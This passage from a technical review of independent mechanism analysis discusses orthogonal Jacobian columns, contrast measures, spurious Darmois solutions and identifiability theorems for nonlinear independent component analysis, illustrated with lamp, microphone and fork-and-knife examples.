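log|det J(z)| = Σ_i log‖∂f/∂z_i(z)‖ at every z,

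where ‖·‖ denotes the length of a vector. Each factor then makes its own separate contribution to the logarithmic change in volume.

Counting each partial derivative as a mechanism stretches the meaning of the term, since under the original principle the whole function f would be a single mechanism. Gresele and colleagues defend this usage with definitions from the philosophy of science, under which a mechanism can be any process by which causes bring about their effects. Even so, the new postulate does not follow from the original principle, which does not cover the parts of a single mechanism.

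The equation holds exactly when the columns are perpendicular to each other. The absolute value of the determinant is the volume of the parallelepiped that the columns span. We can compute this volume one column at a time, multiplying by the height of each new column above the space spanned by the earlier ones. The height is at most the column's length, and the two are equal only if the column is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The volume is therefore at most the product of the lengths, a result known as Hadamard's inequality, with equality only if all the columns are perpendicular.

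Many earlier restrictions specify the form of the mixing function. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* points out that such forms suit particular applications but not most problems in representation learning. It groups the assumption that the Jacobian has orthogonal columns with other assumptions about the Jacobian, such as sparsity. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) describes the combination of orthogonal columns and independent factors as a nonlinear generalisation of linear independent component analysis. A function with orthogonal Jacobian columns can still bend space strongly, because the directions of the columns may change from point to point.

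Gresele and colleagues also offer an interpretation in terms of interventions. Suppose that we change the distribution of each factor separately by transforming its values. If the factors are independent and the postulate holds, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new data distributions is a sum of terms, one for each factor. This result doesn't require the postulate, because an invertible mixing function leaves the divergence unchanged. The divergence between the data distributions therefore equals the divergence between the factor distributions, which is a sum whenever the factors are independent. So the decomposition is not a reason to prefer orthogonal influences.

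### Measuring departures from orthogonality

The local contrast measures how far a model is from satisfying the postulate at one point:

c(f, z) = Σ_i log‖∂f/∂z_i(z)‖ − log|det J(z)|.

Hadamard's inequality implies that the local contrast c(f, z) is never negative and is zero only where the columns of the Jacobian of f are perpendicular. The global contrast C(f, p) is the average of c(f, z) over the distribution p of the latent factors. It is zero if the columns are perpendicular everywhere except on a set of probability zero.

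With two factors, the local contrast depends only on the angle between the columns. If the angle is α, the area of the parallelogram is the product of the two lengths and sin α, so the contrast is −log(sin α).

The lamp on a swivelling arm satisfies the postulate. The columns of its Jacobian have lengths 1 and r, and the determinant is r, so the contrast is log 1 + log r − log r = 0 at every position. But if one microphone records both voices equally and the other records only the second voice, the columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with lengths 1 and √2 and determinant 1, so the contrast is log √2, or about 0.35. The table also includes the two models of the party in which each microphone picks up the farther voice at half strength.

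| Model | Columns of the Jacobian | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on an arm | (cos φ, sin φ) and (−r sin φ, r cos φ) | 0 |
| Second microphone records only the second voice | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.35 |
| Party, with the voices as factors | (1, ½) and (½, 1) | 0.51 |
| Party, with their sum and difference as factors | (¾, ¾) and (¼, −¼) | 0 |

In the last two rows, the true model violates the postulate, while the model whose factors blend the voices satisfies it exactly. Statistical independence still rules out the sum and the difference of the voices as factors, unless the voices are Gaussian with equal variance. If they are, a search for independent factors with orthogonal influences would choose the wrong model.

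The contrast is not affected by the harmless ambiguities of nonlinear mixing. Reordering the factors reorders the columns, which changes neither the sum of the log lengths nor the absolute value of the determinant. Replacing factor Z_i by h_i(Z_i), where h_i is invertible and smooth, divides column i by h_i′(z_i). This subtracts log|h_i′(z_i)| from both the sum of the log lengths and the log determinant, so the changes cancel. The global contrast is also unchanged, because it averages the same local values with the same probabilities. Rescaling the factors to be uniform, which makes the older criterion useless, therefore does not affect this one. A model with orthogonal influences can thus satisfy both criteria at once.

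An analogous condition on the rows of the Jacobian would not have this property. Each row describes how one recording depends on all the factors, so rescaling a factor changes the angles between rows. Similarly, rescaling a recording changes the angles between columns, so the contrast on the columns depends on the scales of the recordings. If we measure the lamp's horizontal position in units half as large as those for its vertical position, the columns are no longer perpendicular at most lamp angles, and the global contrast rises from 0 to log(9/8), about 0.12, when all lamp angles are equally likely. But rotating the coordinates of the data leaves the contrast unchanged. The postulate thus assumes that distances in the data space are meaningful, much as the trace condition assumes this for the space of the cause.

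### Which spurious solutions have a positive contrast

By Theorem 4.7 of Gresele and colleagues, every solution from the Darmois construction has a strictly positive global contrast if the mixing function and the densities are smooth and at least two of the recordings are dependent.

The proof starts from the fact that each Darmois output depends only on its own recording and the earlier ones. The Jacobian of the construction is therefore triangular, and so is the Jacobian of its inverse, which serves as the mixing function. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, and each column is at least as long as its diagonal entry, so the contrast can be zero only if all off-diagonal entries are zero. Each recording would then depend on a single factor, and since the factors are independent, the recordings would be too, which contradicts the assumption.

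If the true model has a contrast of zero, the theorem lets us distinguish it from any Darmois solution. Otherwise, a Darmois solution can have a lower contrast than the true model. In the party example with uniform voices, the Darmois solution that starts with the first microphone has a global contrast of about 0.29, compared with 0.51 for the true model, so minimising the contrast would favour the Darmois solution. We could avoid the problem here by whitening the recordings first, because this makes the columns of any linear mixing of uncorrelated factors perpendicular. No general linear correction of this kind exists for nonlinear mixing.

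The assumption that the recordings are dependent is also essential. Gresele and colleagues note that a different distribution for the lamp's arm length and angle can make its two coordinates independent and Gaussian. This happens if the angle is uniform and the arm length r has a density proportional to r·exp(−r²/2). The Darmois construction then only replaces each coordinate with its percentile, so its contrast is zero. The positions can be modeled with either an arm length and an angle or a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Both models fit perfectly with independent factors and orthogonal influences, although each factor of the second model mixes those of the first.

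Theorem 4.12 covers the rotation through a Gaussian, but only for conformal mixing functions, which preserve angles. At any given point, the columns of a conformal function's Jacobian are perpendicular and have the same length, although that length may vary from point to point. The lamp's mixing function is not conformal, because its Jacobian columns have lengths 1 and r. The theorem also requires the rotation to mix at least one non-Gaussian factor with others, rather than leaving it alone or moving it to another position. Under these conditions, the rotated model has a positive global contrast.

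For two factors, the reason is a short calculation. Let λ be the common length of the columns, and let s1 and s2 be the rates at which the two factors change with their Gaussian values. After a rotation by θ, the inner product of the new columns is, up to sign,

λ²(s1² − s2²) sin θ cos θ.

When θ is not a multiple of 90 degrees, this is zero everywhere only if s1 and s2 are equal everywhere. Since s1 depends only on the first factor and s2 only on the second, both would have to be constant, so both factors would be Gaussian with the same variance. For two uniform factors and a rotation of 45 degrees, the global contrast is about 0.31 for any conformal mixing function.

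The restriction to conformal functions is severe. A theorem of Liouville shows that, in three or more dimensions, the only such functions are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and inversion in a sphere, which swaps the sphere's inside and outside. Functions with orthogonal influences form a larger class, but Theorem 4.12 covers only the conformal ones. Both theorems also rule out only particular families of spurious solutions, so others may remain.

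### The experiments of 2021

Gresele and colleagues tested the contrast on simulated data with uniform factors. Most of the mixing functions were random Möbius transformations, which are conformal and nonlinear, so the true models satisfied the postulate exactly. They obtained Darmois solutions from samples by training normalising flows, which are invertible neural networks with a computable density, and constraining their Jacobians to be triangular.

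The contrast of the learned Darmois solution was clearly above zero for all 1,000 random mixing functions in two dimensions. The same was true for 50 random mixing functions in each of 2, 3, 5 and 10 dimensions, and the contrast generally rose with the dimension. In a further 50 runs with randomly scaled and shifted versions of the lamp's mixing function, which is not conformal, the smallest contrast was 0.01. When the true factors were mapped to a Gaussian, rotated and mapped back, the contrast rose and fell with the angle and returned to zero at multiples of 90 degrees, as Theorem 4.12 predicts.

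They also used random neural networks with two, three or four layers as mixing functions in five dimensions, with 20 networks of each depth. These networks do not satisfy the postulate, and the contrast of the true model grew with the number of layers. But unlike in the party example, the true model still typically had a lower contrast than the Darmois solutions.

A second set of experiments used the contrast to find the factors. Ordinary training chooses the model with the highest average log-likelihood, and Gresele and colleagues subtracted the contrast multiplied by a weight λ:

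average log-likelihood − λ · C(f, p).

With λ = 0, the objective is ordinary maximum likelihood. With λ = 1, the log determinant in the likelihood cancels the one in the contrast, leaving only the column lengths. The objective is then the log-likelihood the model would have if its columns kept their lengths but were perpendicular.

They trained 50 models for each of the penalty weights 0, 0.5 and 1, in both five and seven dimensions. Most of the models fitted the data well at every weight, though some in seven dimensions did not. The penalised models recovered the true factors better than the unpenalised ones, as measured by the average rank correlation between recovered and true factors and by a distance that is zero only if each recovered factor depends on a single true factor. Weights of 0.5 and 1 gave similar results. A standard algorithm for linear independent component analysis did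 worse than the penalised models but better than the unpenalised ones. In tests with linear true mixing in two and five dimensions, the penalised models recovered the factors almost perfectly.

The unpenalised models are the right comparison because they fit the data well without recovering the factors. But the mixing functions in the recovery experiments were designed to satisfy the postulate, so the results show what the penalty can do when its assumption is correct, not whether the assumption is correct for recordings or photographs. The method is also slow, because the computation needed for the objective grows with the cube of the dimension. Training one model took roughly five to six hours in these low-dimensional tests.

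### Would random influences be perpendicular?

The main argument for expecting orthogonality in real data is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Gresele and colleagues suggest imagining that the direction of each factor's influence is drawn independently, with all directions equally likely. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two such directions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so in 100 dimensions the angle is usually within about 6 degrees of a right angle.

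However, the contrast depends on all the columns together. Suppose there are d random columns in n dimensions. If all the cosines are small, the contrast is approximately half the sum of their squares. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of columns, and the squared cosine of each pair averages 1/n, so the average contrast is about

d(d − 1)/(4n).

The contrast is small only if n is much larger than d². When there are as many factors as dimensions, the approximation breaks down, and an exact calculation shows that the contrast grows roughly as n/2. This happens because the first n − 1 columns leave only one direction perpendicular to them all, and on average only 1/n of the last column's squared length lies in that direction.

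| Factors | Dimensions of the data | Average contrast for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 51 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

The theorems and experiments of Gresele and colleagues (2021) all assume equal numbers of factors and dimensions, and in that setting the argument from chance is evidence against the postulate. If 100 influences were drawn at random in 100 dimensions, a contrast of zero would be extremely unlikely, and a genericity test based on random rotations of the columns would reject a model with zero contrast. Gresele and colleagues describe the postulate as an approximation to high-dimensional behavior, which is accurate for each pair of columns but not for all of them at once.

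### More measurements than factors

The argument is more likely to hold when a few factors generate data with many coordinates. According to the manifold hypothesis, many high-dimensional data sets lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. For example, all photographs of a lamp from a fixed camera might depend on only ten factors, even if each photograph has 10,000 pixels. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023) extend the theory to this case in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*.

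The Jacobian then has more rows than columns and no determinant, so Ghosh and colleagues replace log|det J| with ½ log det(JᵀJ), which still measures the volume that the columns span. The new contrast keeps the properties of the old one, including invariance to the order and scale of the factors. They also show that it excludes rotations through a Gaussian, again for conformal functions. The Darmois construction does not apply directly, because it returns as many outputs as there are recordings. They therefore rotate the true factors, apply the construction to the result, and prove that this spurious solution has a positive contrast under similar conditions.

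Their main result makes the argument from chance precise. For a linear function with d columns drawn independently and without a preferred direction in m dimensions, the probability that the contrast is at most δ is at least

1 − exp(2 log d − κ(m − 1)δ²/d²),

where κ is a positive constant, provided this expression is not negative. As m grows with d fixed, the probability approaches one. Ghosh and colleagues state the condition as m being much larger than d, but the d² in the formula shows that more is necessary. With 100 factors and 1,000 dimensions, m is ten times d, and the average contrast is still 2.6. With ten factors and 10,000 pixels it would be only about 0.002.

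Nonlinear functions are harder to draw at random. Ghosh and colleagues divide the latent space into a grid and use a linear function in each cell. Neighbouring pieces must agree along their whole shared boundary, which prevents us from drawing all the columns afresh in each cell. Their solution is to change only the column of the factor whose axis crosses the boundary. After smoothing the corners, they obtain the same probability bound for functions of the form

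f(z) = f1(z1) + … + fd(zd).

In such a function, the effect of changing one factor never depends on the others. It therefore cannot describe the lamp, which moves farther for the same turn when the arm is longer, or a photograph in which the brightness of the light multiplies the colour of an object. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other ways to sample functions that nearly satisfy the postulate, but their theorem does not show that nonlinear functions with interacting factors typically do.

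The assumption that no direction is preferred is also open to doubt. Gresele and colleagues mention concert halls as an exception, since architects shape the acoustics so that sounds from different parts of the stage reach the audience in similar ways, which makes the columns more nearly parallel. This can also happen without deliberate design. If every microphone adds the voices with positive weights, no entry of either column is negative, and the columns can be perpendicular only if no microphone picks up both voices. With two voices and weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the angle between the columns approaches about 41 degrees instead of 90 as the number of microphones grows, and the contrast approaches 0.41 instead of 0.

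## Is independence of mechanisms stronger than statistical independence?

Gresele and colleagues use the two kinds of independence together, requiring orthogonal influences in addition to statistically independent factors, but others rank one above the other. In their paper on layered generators, Besserve and colleagues write that earlier work has emphasised the "superiority to statistical independence" of independent mechanisms, and they cite two papers. Neither paper proves that independent mechanisms are superior in general, and whether independence of mechanisms is stronger depends on what "stronger" means.

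### What the cited papers argue

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) make two objections to statistical independence in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*. They call it too restrictive because many properties of real images are related. For example, skin colour and hair colour are correlated, so a model that gives each its own independent factor cannot match a collection of photographs. They also call it insufficient because infinitely many entangled solutions satisfy it.

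These objections require opposite changes. Statistical independence is too restrictive because it excludes true models, and insufficient because it admits false ones, so a good replacement would have to be weaker in one respect and stronger in another.

In the other cited paper, a study of more than 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues don't compare the two notions. They mention independent causal mechanisms only in their conclusions, as "one potential approach" to supplying the assumptions that unsupervised learning needs. Their evidence concerns the weakness of statistical independence. On average, the choice among six methods that encourage it explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Including how strongly each method encouraged it raised this to 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. This is a good reason to look for another condition, but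 it doesn't show that independence of mechanisms would do better.

### Variables and mechanisms

Statistical independence applies to random variables, while independence of mechanisms applies to the functions and distributions that produce them. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) describes independence of mechanisms as independence in the non-statistical sense of "no fine tuning".

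Suppose two dice are loaded in the same unusual way, so that their six probabilities agree to many decimal places. Their throws are statistically independent, since the result of one doesn't change the odds for the other. But their mechanisms are not independent, because a description of one die also describes the other.

In the weather station example, by contrast, altitude and temperature are dependent but the mechanisms share no information. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that a list of the altitudes of further stations, without their temperatures, should not help us learn to predict temperature from altitude. A list of further temperatures may help us learn to predict altitude from temperature, because the distribution of an effect can contain information about how to predict its cause. The statistical dependence between altitude and temperature is the same in both directions, so it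 cannot explain this difference.

Mechanisms can be treated as random variables. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) mentions the option of giving them independent prior distributions. If we had a thousand parties, each with a room and a set of voices drawn at random, we could test whether the properties of the rooms and voices are statistically independent across parties. But a researcher usually has recordings from only one party, and a correlation can't be measured from a sample of one. Tests based on random transformations avoid this problem only when nearly all draws would look alike.

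### Neither condition implies the other

To compare the logical strength of independence of mechanisms and statistical independence, we have to apply both to the same object, such as a generative model with mixing function f and factor distribution p. One condition is stronger if every model that meets it also meets the other.

By this standard, neither is stronger. In the trace example, Gaussian causes with independent coordinates failed the condition, and a cause with correlated coordinates passed. The same is true of orthogonal influences. The two voices at the party are independent, but their influences on the microphones are not orthogonal. The lamp's arm length and angle have orthogonal influences at every setting, even if the owner makes them dependent by extending the arm only when it points at the desk.

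Each condition is also easy to meet on its own. The Darmois construction finds independent factors for practically any data. Treating the recordings themselves as the latent factors is an even simpler way to get orthogonal influences. The mixing function is then the identity, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix, whose columns are perpendicular whatever the data.

For example, suppose two voices are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the mixing rotates them by 45 degrees. The table lists three models that fit the recordings perfectly and gives the contrast for each, which measures departures from orthogonality.

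| Latent factors | Statistically independent? | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| The two voices | Yes | 0 |
| The recordings themselves | No | 0 |
| The Darmois outputs | Yes | 0.13 |

Statistical independence excludes the second model and orthogonality excludes the third, so only the true model satisfies both. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* describes orthogonality as a local constraint on how each factor acts at a given point, and the distribution of the factors as a global constraint on how their values occur together.

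The best case for calling independence of mechanisms stronger than statistical independence comes from layered generators. All the pairs of layers in the solution set share the same latent input Z, with the same distribution, so the independence of Z's components cannot distinguish between the pairs. The generic ratio can, at least sometimes. It detected the mixed pair of the eye generator, but it also accepted two pairs that put the whole picture into a single layer.

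Testing the hidden layer V for statistical independence doesn't solve the problem, even though V does differ from pair to pair, because we have no reason to expect the components of the true V to be independent. In the eye generator, for example, a dot at one pixel always comes with another dot three pixels away. So independence of mechanisms has an advantage inside a network, but not everywhere. At the first party, statistical independence gave the right answer, while orthogonality ranked the sum and difference of the voices above the voices themselves.

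### Factors that cause one another

Schölkopf and colleagues' more basic objection to independent factors is that the interesting variables in a scene often cause one another. In a structural causal model, only the noise terms have to be independent. Schölkopf and colleagues compare these terms to separate pieces of gossip that get mixed up as they spread through a social network.

Their example of factors that we may want to keep separate despite their dependence is a fork and a knife. Suppose that half of all photographed tables have a fork. Whoever laid the table then treated the knife like the fork nine times out of ten, putting out both or neither. With F and K equal to 1 when the fork and the knife are present, the model is

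F := U1 and K := F if U2 = 0, or 1 − F if U2 = 1,

where U1 is a fair coin and U2 is an independent variable that equals 1 with probability 0.1. Nothing in the first rule is tuned to the second. Still, the fork and the knife appear together in 45 per cent of the pictures, instead of the 25 per cent we would expect if they were independent, and their correlation is 0.8.

A method that requires independent factors therefore cannot return the fork and the knife. It could return the fork and the "mismatch" U2, which is 1 if exactly one of the two objects is present and 0 otherwise. It could also return the knife and the mismatch, which are independent too. Neither pair is convenient for editing pictures. To clear the knives from all tables, we set K to 0. If we have the fork and the mismatch instead, we have to set the mismatch to 1 where there is a fork and to 0 where there is none, so removing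 one object requires checking whether the other is present.

*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of causal generative models, describes a chain in which noise terms produce the causal variables, and the causal variables produce the data. In this account, independent component analysis aims to recover the independent noise terms at the start of the chain, whereas causal representation learning also aims to recover the dependent variables in the middle and the mechanisms that connect them.

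Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that the principle of independent mechanisms is more general and "contains statistical independence as a special case". In that case, the causal graph has no arrows, so each factor depends only on its own noise term and the factors are statistically independent. The converse does not hold, because the two loaded dice share information even though there is no arrow between them.

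A more general condition is logically weaker, because more models satisfy it. The fork-and-knife argument therefore shows that independence of mechanisms suits causally related factors better than statistical independence does, but not that it rules out more models. Statistical independence is still useful. To make a learned model causal, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend making the noise terms statistically independent and the mechanisms independent too.

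### Changing one part at a time

Statistical independence describes a single distribution and makes no promise about what happens when conditions change. Suppose the second guest at a party speaks louder when the first does, but quietens down when the host gestures for silence. In suitable units, the first guest's loudness is L1, the strength of the host's gestures is H, and the second guest's loudness is L2:

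H := 0.83·L1 + N and L2 := 0.83·L1 − H + M,

where L1, N and M are independent. Substituting the first equation into the second gives L2 = M − N, so the two guests' loudness levels are statistically independent. Once the host goes home, H is 0 and L2 = 0.83·L1 + M, which depends on L1. The independence existed only because the number 0.83 turned up in two different mechanisms. Independence of mechanisms treats this as a suspicious coincidence, and in this sense it has more to say about interventions.

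Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues turn the idea of separate changes into a definition for trained networks. They call a group of hidden variables modular if each of its possible values can occur with every possible value of the other variables in the chosen hidden layer. Any change to the group that stays within its own range then gives an output the network could have produced without the change. The definition does not depend on how often each combination occurs. The fork and the knife are correlated but still meet it, because all four combinations of presence and absence occur. They would fail to meet it if knives never appeared without forks.

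By this definition, however, modularity is weaker than statistical independence. If two parts are independent, every combination of their values can occur, at least for the continuous networks with bounded inputs that the paper considers. The definition therefore includes every such model with statistically independent parts and, as intended, some with dependent parts.

Even the Darmois outputs are modular, since we can change one without changing the other and still get a possible recording. But both voices in that recording may have changed. We want separate changes in a causal model to match separate changes in the world. According to the principle of independent mechanisms, the true mechanisms have this property, but a fitted model can be modular without it.

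Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues tested modularity in practice by measuring how much each channel in a hidden layer influenced each pixel of a generated face, then grouping channels with similar influence. Three groups worked well and corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. When the researchers repeated the grouping on partly overlapping sets of channels, the assignments agreed for more than 90 per cent of the shared channels, but agreement dropped considerably with four groups. They then generated two faces and replaced one group's values in the first with those from the second. This could transfer the facial features without changing the hair or leaving visible seams. In a larger network trained on many kinds of objects, similar swaps produced an image of a teddy bear in a tree.

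These networks learned the parts without labels, and some had no special training for disentanglement. That supports looking for separable parts inside a network instead of among its inputs. But a plausible picture is weak evidence about the mechanisms that produce real faces, and the experiments did not compare the swaps with edits of statistically independent factors. The paper's identifiability result applies to a toy network in which each module has its own latent input. Since those inputs are independent, so are the modules, and the result doesn't cover the correlated properties that motivated the work.

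### The case for statistical independence

Statistical independence has the great advantage of an agreed definition. Besserve and colleagues concede in their 2017 paper that it is unclear how to define independence of mechanisms for a given kind of data, and in the paper on layered generators they say that a measure of it is challenging to derive.

Janzing and Schölkopf, quoted by Gresele and colleagues, defend replacing Kolmogorov complexity with something computable as the same sort of compromise needed to test statistical independence. No finite sample can settle whether two variables are statistically independent, so practical tests rely on assumptions about the distribution. Schölkopf and colleagues add that conditional independence is notoriously difficult to test when the conditions involve several continuous variables.

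The comparison is fair only up to a point. A correlation test misses the dependence between two uniform voices after a rotation, but we can recognize the mistake from the definition of statistical independence, and a better test would find the dependence. If two substitutes for independence of mechanisms disagree, we have no computable definition we can use to decide which is wrong.

*DSReg* (2026) requires that different factors affect different sets of observed coordinates, and notes that neither this condition nor orthogonality implies the other. For example, the influences (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal but affect the same two coordinates, while (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) affect different sets but are not orthogonal. It is still an open question which condition recovers the true factors, and for which mixing functions. A stricter rule, under which no two factors affect the same coordinate,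 would imply orthogonality. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) considers both this stricter rule and orthogonality for dependent factors, and finds that orthogonality is not strong enough to identify them in the most general case.

A badly chosen substitute for statistical independence may not exclude any solutions. In linear independent component analysis, researchers usually scale the factors to variance 1, and Gresele and colleagues point out that every mixing matrix then satisfies the trace condition. Similarly, every mixing satisfies the information-geometric criterion when the factors are uniform. In these cases, replacing statistical independence with either criterion would remove a condition that solves the linear problem without adding any constraint.

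| Condition | What it relates | How to test it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical independence | Random variables, here the latent factors | Compare the joint distribution of the factors with the product of their separate distributions | Models with dependent factors, including true ones whose factors cause one another |
| Independence of mechanisms | The functions and distributions of a causal process | No direct test, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable | Models whose mechanisms share information |
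| Genericity | A cause, or a hidden layer, and the mechanism that acts on it | Compare the contrast with its average over random transformations | Matches that the contrast detects, but none if the cause is already symmetric under the group |
| Orthogonal influences | The columns of the Jacobian | Compute the contrast of the mixing function | Models with overlapping influences, including Darmois solutions for dependent recordings |

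## What orthogonal influences identify when the latent factors are independent

The theorems of Gresele and colleagues exclude only particular families of spurious solutions for models with independent factors and orthogonal influences. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, looked for theorems that cover every spurious solution. They compared classes of mixing functions by their rigidity, meaning how much a condition on the Jacobian at each point restricts the function as a whole.

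Suppose the true model has mixing function f, and a rival model with mixing function g fits the data equally well. The transition map h = g⁻¹∘f then turns the true factors into the rival's factors, which are also independent. The rival is spurious if h mixes the factors and harmless otherwise. To show that a class of mixing functions is identifiable, we have to rule out every spurious rival within it.

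### Functions that preserve lengths or angles

The most rigid class contains the local isometries, whose Jacobian columns are perpendicular and all have length 1. An example is rolling a sheet of paper into a tube, which bends the sheet without stretching any part of it. If z1 and z2 are the coordinates of a point on the sheet, rolling moves it to (cos z1, sin z1, z2), and the Jacobian columns are (−sin z1, cos z1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

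Buchholz and colleagues credit Horan, Richardson and Weiss with proving in 2021 that this class is identifiable. If f and g are both local isometries, h also preserves lengths. Because h maps the latent space into a space of the same dimension, it cannot bend the latent space and can only rotate, reflect and shift it. The remaining problem is linear and can be solved if the factors are statistically independent and at most one is Gaussian.

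Conformal functions are more flexible, because the common length of the columns may vary from point to point. Buchholz and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that three or more independent factors mixed by a conformal function are identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and one common change of scale. At most one factor may be Gaussian, and each factor's density must be positive and twice differentiable on some interval, however short. A corollary allows each factor to be transformed separately before the conformal function is applied. The factors are then identifiable up to order and a separate transformation of each, provided that no conformal model with two or more Gaussian factors could have produced the same data.

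The proof applies Liouville's theorem to the transition map. Inverses and compositions of conformal functions are conformal, so h is a conformal map between spaces of equal dimension, even if the data have thousands of coordinates. With three or more factors it must therefore have the form

h(z) = b + αA(z − a)/‖z − a‖^ε, with ε equal to 0 or 2,

where a and b are fixed points, α is a number and A is a rotation or reflection. The mixing function itself can be much less rigid, because conformal functions from a few factors into a space of many more dimensions form a rich class.

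If ε is 0, h is linear apart from a shift, and the linear theorem applies. If ε is 2, h contains an inversion, and the proof must show that the inversion makes the factors dependent. When each factor ranges over a bounded interval, independent factors fill a box. The inversion z/‖z‖² turns the plane z1 = 1 into a sphere of radius ½ around the point (½, 0, 0), and only planes through the centre of inversion stay flat. Two parallel faces of a box cannot both pass through the centre, so at least one becomes curved and the result is not a box. For unbounded factors, a longer calculation shows that the factors could remain independent only if their densities were proportional to powers of the factors. A power has an infinite integral over the half-line, so it cannot be a probability density.

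Liouville's theorem does not apply when there are only two factors. By the Riemann mapping theorem, a conformal map exists between any two regions of the plane without holes (other than the whole plane), including any two rectangles. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that conformal mixing of two factors is identifiable up to a rotation if we know where the mixing function sends one point. Theorem 3 of Buchholz and colleagues removes the rotation ambiguity and does not require a known point. It assumes that each factor ranges over a bounded interval and that its density there lies between two positive constants.

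Unless h is linear, it sends at least one corner of the true factors' rectangle to a point on a side of the rival's rectangle, turning the right angle there into a straight one. Near that corner, h behaves like the squaring of a complex number, which doubles angles and multiplies small areas at distance r from the corner by 4r². The density of the true factors equals the density of the rival's factors times this area ratio, up to a constant, so the density of the true factors would have to fall to zero at the corner, which the assumed positive minimum rules out. The same conclusion holds for factors that range over the whole plane, if at most one of them is Gaussian.

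### Orthogonal influences and round clouds of data

Orthogonal influences require only that the columns be perpendicular. Their lengths may differ, which makes the class considerably larger. With four factors, for example, we can apply any conformal function of the plane to the first two and another to the last two. All four columns are then perpendicular, and no finite list of parameters describes all such functions.

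The transition map no longer has to belong to the same class. The function that turns the lamp's arm length and angle into its position has orthogonal influences, but its inverse generally does not. The columns of the inverse's Jacobian are (cos φ, −(sin φ)/r) and (sin φ, (cos φ)/r). Their inner product is sin φ cos φ (1 − 1/r²), which is zero only when the arm has length 1 or the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. We therefore know less about h than in the conformal case.

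Requiring orthogonal influences also rules out a single way of mixing the factors that produces spurious solutions for every allowed function, as the rotation through a Gaussian does when functions are unrestricted. Buchholz and colleagues show that if a change to the factors preserves orthogonality when applied before every function with orthogonal influences, it can only reorder the factors and transform each one separately. Any other spurious solution therefore has to fit the particular mixing function.

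Such solutions exist. Consider points in a three-dimensional cloud whose density depends only on the distance from its centre. We can describe each point by its distance r from the centre, its relative height c = x3/r and its longitude φ:

x = (r√(1 − c²) cos φ, r√(1 − c²) sin φ, rc).

For any spherically symmetric distribution, the factors r, c and φ are independent, with c uniform between −1 and 1 and φ uniform around the circle. The columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular, with lengths 1, r/√(1 − c²) and r√(1 − c²).

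Now tip the axis over, so that we measure height along the first coordinate instead of the third. The cloud looks the same from every side, so the new distance, height and longitude have the same distributions as before and are again independent. Their influences are also orthogonal, because rotating the data leaves the angles between columns unchanged. But the new relative height is

c′ = √(1 − c²) cos φ,

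which depends on both of the old angular factors. At c = 0, changing only the longitude from 60 to 90 degrees lowers c′ from 0.5 to 0. Every direction of the axis gives another perfect fit, and the data contain no trace of the true one.

Proposition 1 of Buchholz and colleagues extends this to any number of dimensions and any rotation-invariant distribution with a smooth density. In two dimensions, rotating the data only adds a constant to the polar angle, so it does not mix the factors. In three dimensions, a Gaussian cloud also permits Cartesian coordinates, as Gaussian lamp positions do in the plane. It also permits cylindrical coordinates, which are the distance from an axis, the angle around it and the height along it.

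Buchholz and colleagues regard these cases as exceptions, like Gaussian factors in the linear theorem, and conjecture that typical models with orthogonal influences are identifiable. The comparison is reasonable, since most distributions are not exactly round. But forbidding Gaussian factors does not help here, because transforming each factor separately can give it any distribution. A theorem therefore has to restrict the data or the mixing function. In practice, a limited sample can leave the direction of the axis in doubt even when the cloud is only nearly round.

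### Deforming a model without changing the data

For general models with orthogonal influences, Buchholz and colleagues prove a weaker property called local identifiability. They take the factors to be uniform on the unit cube, which is always possible by transforming each factor separately. The definition compares the true mixing function f_t with an alternative g_t, both of which may change smoothly with a parameter t, such as time. The two functions are equal at t = 0. At every t, they belong to the class under study, give the same data distribution, and agree at all latent points within some fixed distance of the cube's surface. The class is locally identifiable if these conditions imply that g_t = f_t at every t.

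This means that, for a fixed true function, we cannot gradually deform the correct model into a spurious one in the interior of the cube without changing the data distribution or leaving the class. "Local" refers to this gradual change away from the surface, though the deformation may eventually become large.

Theorem 4 states that functions with orthogonal influences are locally identifiable. The proof looks at the velocity X(z) with which the transition map starts to move each latent point z. The uniform distribution stays uniform only if points do not pile up anywhere, which means that the sum of the derivatives ∂X_i/∂z_i is zero. The columns stay perpendicular only if

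Λ_i ∂X_i/∂z_j + Λ_j ∂X_j/∂z_i = 0 for all i ≠ j,

where Λ_i is the squared length of column i. Dividing by Λ_j, differentiating with respect to z_j and adding up over j gives

∂²X_i/∂z_i² = Σ_{j≠i} ∂/∂z_j [(Λ_i/Λ_j) ∂X_i/∂z_j].

This is a wave equation in which the factor z_i acts as time. Because the two models agree near the surface, X is zero there. The wave therefore starts at zero and at rest, stays zero at the edges, and has no source, so X_i is zero throughout the cube. The proof repeats the argument for the higher derivatives with respect to t, which is why the deformations must be analytic in t, meaning that they can be written as power series in t.

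To apply the theorem in the party example, we would need to know the correct model at the start, and afterwards the true voices behind every recording in which either voice is close to its minimum or maximum. A researcher who has only the recordings knows neither of these things. The theorem also doesn't rule out isolated spurious solutions, which can't be reached by gradually deforming the true model.

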